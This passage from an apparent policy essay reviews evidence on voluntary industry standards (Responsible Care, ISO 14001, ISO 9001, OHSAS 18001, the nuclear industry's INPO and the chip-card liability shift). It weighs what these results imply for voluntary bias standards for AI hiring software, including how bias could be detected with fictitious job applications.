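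This second result is less secure than the first. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own earlier record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But that comparison relies only on the few companies that joined or left the programme after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. It is safer to conclude that the programme did not help its members cut pollution than that it made their performance worse.

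Responsible Care could still have advertised that the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Only a comparison group could show that companies outside the programme also made large cuts. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have helped by directing outside pressure at non-members.

Two 2013 papers by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used data up to 2001. One estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. The other found that the programme cut accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. Both results make sense if companies put most effort into preventing what costs them money. An explosion wrecks a company's equipment and stops production, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on neighbours.

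The chemical industry eventually changed Responsible Care. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman answered the criticism by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and need clear, impartial checks. The original Responsible Care faced some outside pressure but had no such checks.

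### The ISO standards

ISO 14001 is the closest of the four to ISO/IEC 42001, because both cover an organisation's processes and let it set its own targets. Potoski and Prakash describe ISO 14001 as having a "weak sword" because its monitoring and sanctions are mild. They still found that certified plants reduced emissions more than uncertified ones, after accounting for each plant's earlier emissions and legal record and for the possibility that cleaner plants were more likely to join. In a companion paper on about 3,700 plants, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, they found that joining also improved compliance with government regulations.

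Other studies have not always agreed. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019), a study of American makers of transport equipment, suggests that certification can reduce on-site pollution at large firms, but gives little reason to rely on it for small firms or for off-site pollution. An earlier version of the paper, *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, lists four studies that found no relationship between certification and environmental performance. It also suggests that some heavy polluters get certified to reduce public pressure and attract fewer inspections, which could explain part of the disagreement. In *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, published eight years after their first result, Potoski and Prakash (2013) acknowledged that the debate was still open.

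The evidence for ISO 9001 is more favourable, but it mostly concerns benefits to the company. Levine and Toffel estimated how likely each company was to adopt the standard, then compared adopters with similar companies that had not adopted it. They found that adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

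Better management is one explanation for the growth. Another is that many customers buy only from certified suppliers, so a certificate can increase sales even if nothing changes on the factory floor. Matching cannot separate the two, because both would result from adopting the standard.

OHSAS 18001 is designed specifically to reduce workplace injuries and has a better record of doing so. Viswanathan and colleagues combined records from some of the world's largest certification companies with US government injury data. Certified workplaces had fewer injuries than comparable ones even before certification, and the number fell further afterward. BSI, which sells such certificates, puts the fall at 20% relative to matched workplaces. Safer workplaces were therefore more likely to be certified, the reverse of the selection effect in Responsible Care, perhaps because safer firms find it easier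 to pass an outside audit. In a sample of 5,147 Spanish firms, however, certification was more common in industries with worse accident records and was only loosely related to safety.

Outside audits may therefore explain why the ISO standards have a better record than the early Responsible Care programme. They cannot be the whole explanation, because some studies of ISO 14001 found no effect. The programmes also differed in their members, their subjects and the existing laws that applied to them.

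### Nuclear power and chip cards

The American nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a power reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO's inspectors visit the plants, grade them and report to the companies' chief executives. Joseph Rees, who wrote a 1994 book about INPO, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s.

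INPO probably did not cause all of the improvement, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Researchers cannot compare members with non-members because every company is a member. But the improvement was large, and it is fairly clear why companies took INPO seriously. Rees called the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Regulation also limited competition between the companies, so a careful company did not lose customers to less careful competitors.

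Chip cards are an example of a voluntary standard that succeeded with private enforcement. American shops were slow to accept cards with chips, which are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes, and no federal law required them to. Until October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when somebody used a counterfeit in a shop. The card networks then changed their contracts so that a shop without a chip reader generally bore the loss from a copied chip card. Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at the shops that had upgraded.

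Some of that fraud moved to the internet, where a chip reader makes no difference, so total losses fell by less. Still, the networks had increased L, the loss a firm avoids by adopting a standard, without a new law. They could do this because every shop that takes cards has to accept their terms. They also had good data, since a customer who sees an unfamiliar payment complains to the bank, and the bank knows the amount and the shop.

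A large employer could copy part of this arrangement by requiring the vendor of a hiring tool to pay any discrimination damages unless the vendor had met a named bias standard. The clause would matter only if somebody detected the discrimination, and rejected applicants have no equivalent of the bank statement that shows a cardholder a fraudulent charge.

### Applying the results to AI fairness

Without a law that required chemical plants to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined Responsible Care, King and Lenox could not have discovered that the program was not working. They note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Hiring software is one of them, because no public register records how often each tool selects applicants from each group, and New York's published audits cover few employers. If a voluntary bias standard failed in the same way,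 its supporters could believe for years that it was working.

Researchers would also have to agree on what to measure. Experts disagree about how to weigh one toxic chemical against another, but King and Lenox's findings did not change when they tried a different set of toxicity weights. Changing the fairness metric, however, can reverse a finding. When the vendor in the earlier example equalised false positive rates at the expense of precision, two studies using the same data could have reached opposite conclusions about whether fairness had improved or deteriorated.

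The ISO 14001 result is encouraging for AI management standards, but it comes from plants that the Clean Air Act already regulated as major sources of pollution. Those plants faced emission limits, inspections and possible fines whether or not they adopted the standard, so the result shows only what the standard added to the law. It supports using ISO/IEC 42001 alongside binding rules on bias, but provides no evidence about using it in place of them.

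The ISO 9001 approach may work well for AI problems that customers notice. If a hiring tool crashes or recommends people who cannot do the job, the employer complains or buys another one. Bias against qualified applicants mostly harms people who are not the customer, as the chemical industry's routine emissions did. Workplace injuries fall in between, because an injured worker at least knows about the injury and can claim compensation from the employer.

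Short and Toffel's finding that close surveillance made plants keep their promises probably applies to AI too, but such surveillance would be harder to achieve. An environmental inspector knows where the factories are, while a labour inspector first has to find out which employers use screening software. New York mostly waited for complaints, so it provided little of this scrutiny.

The nuclear example fits the companies that build the most powerful AI models better than it fits vendors of hiring software. Few companies build these models, and a disaster at one could bring strict regulation on all of them, so they have a reason to watch one another. However, they compete much harder than the nuclear companies did. Hiring vendors are numerous, and a biased tool from one does little damage to the reputation of the others, which might even gain its customers.

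Outsiders can measure some discrimination without a firm's cooperation. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about 2 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. Researchers could use this method to compare employers whose software vendors hold a certificate with similar employers whose vendors do not. The results would reflect the employer's whole hiring process, including the recruiters, but applicants experience that whole process too.

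By a rough calculation, such a study would need about 230,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if certification cut the gap from 2 percentage points to 1. That is nearly three times as many as Kline, Rose and Walters sent. The calculation assumes that about 24% of applications get a reply. Researchers would also need to know which software each employer uses, and few employers disclose this.
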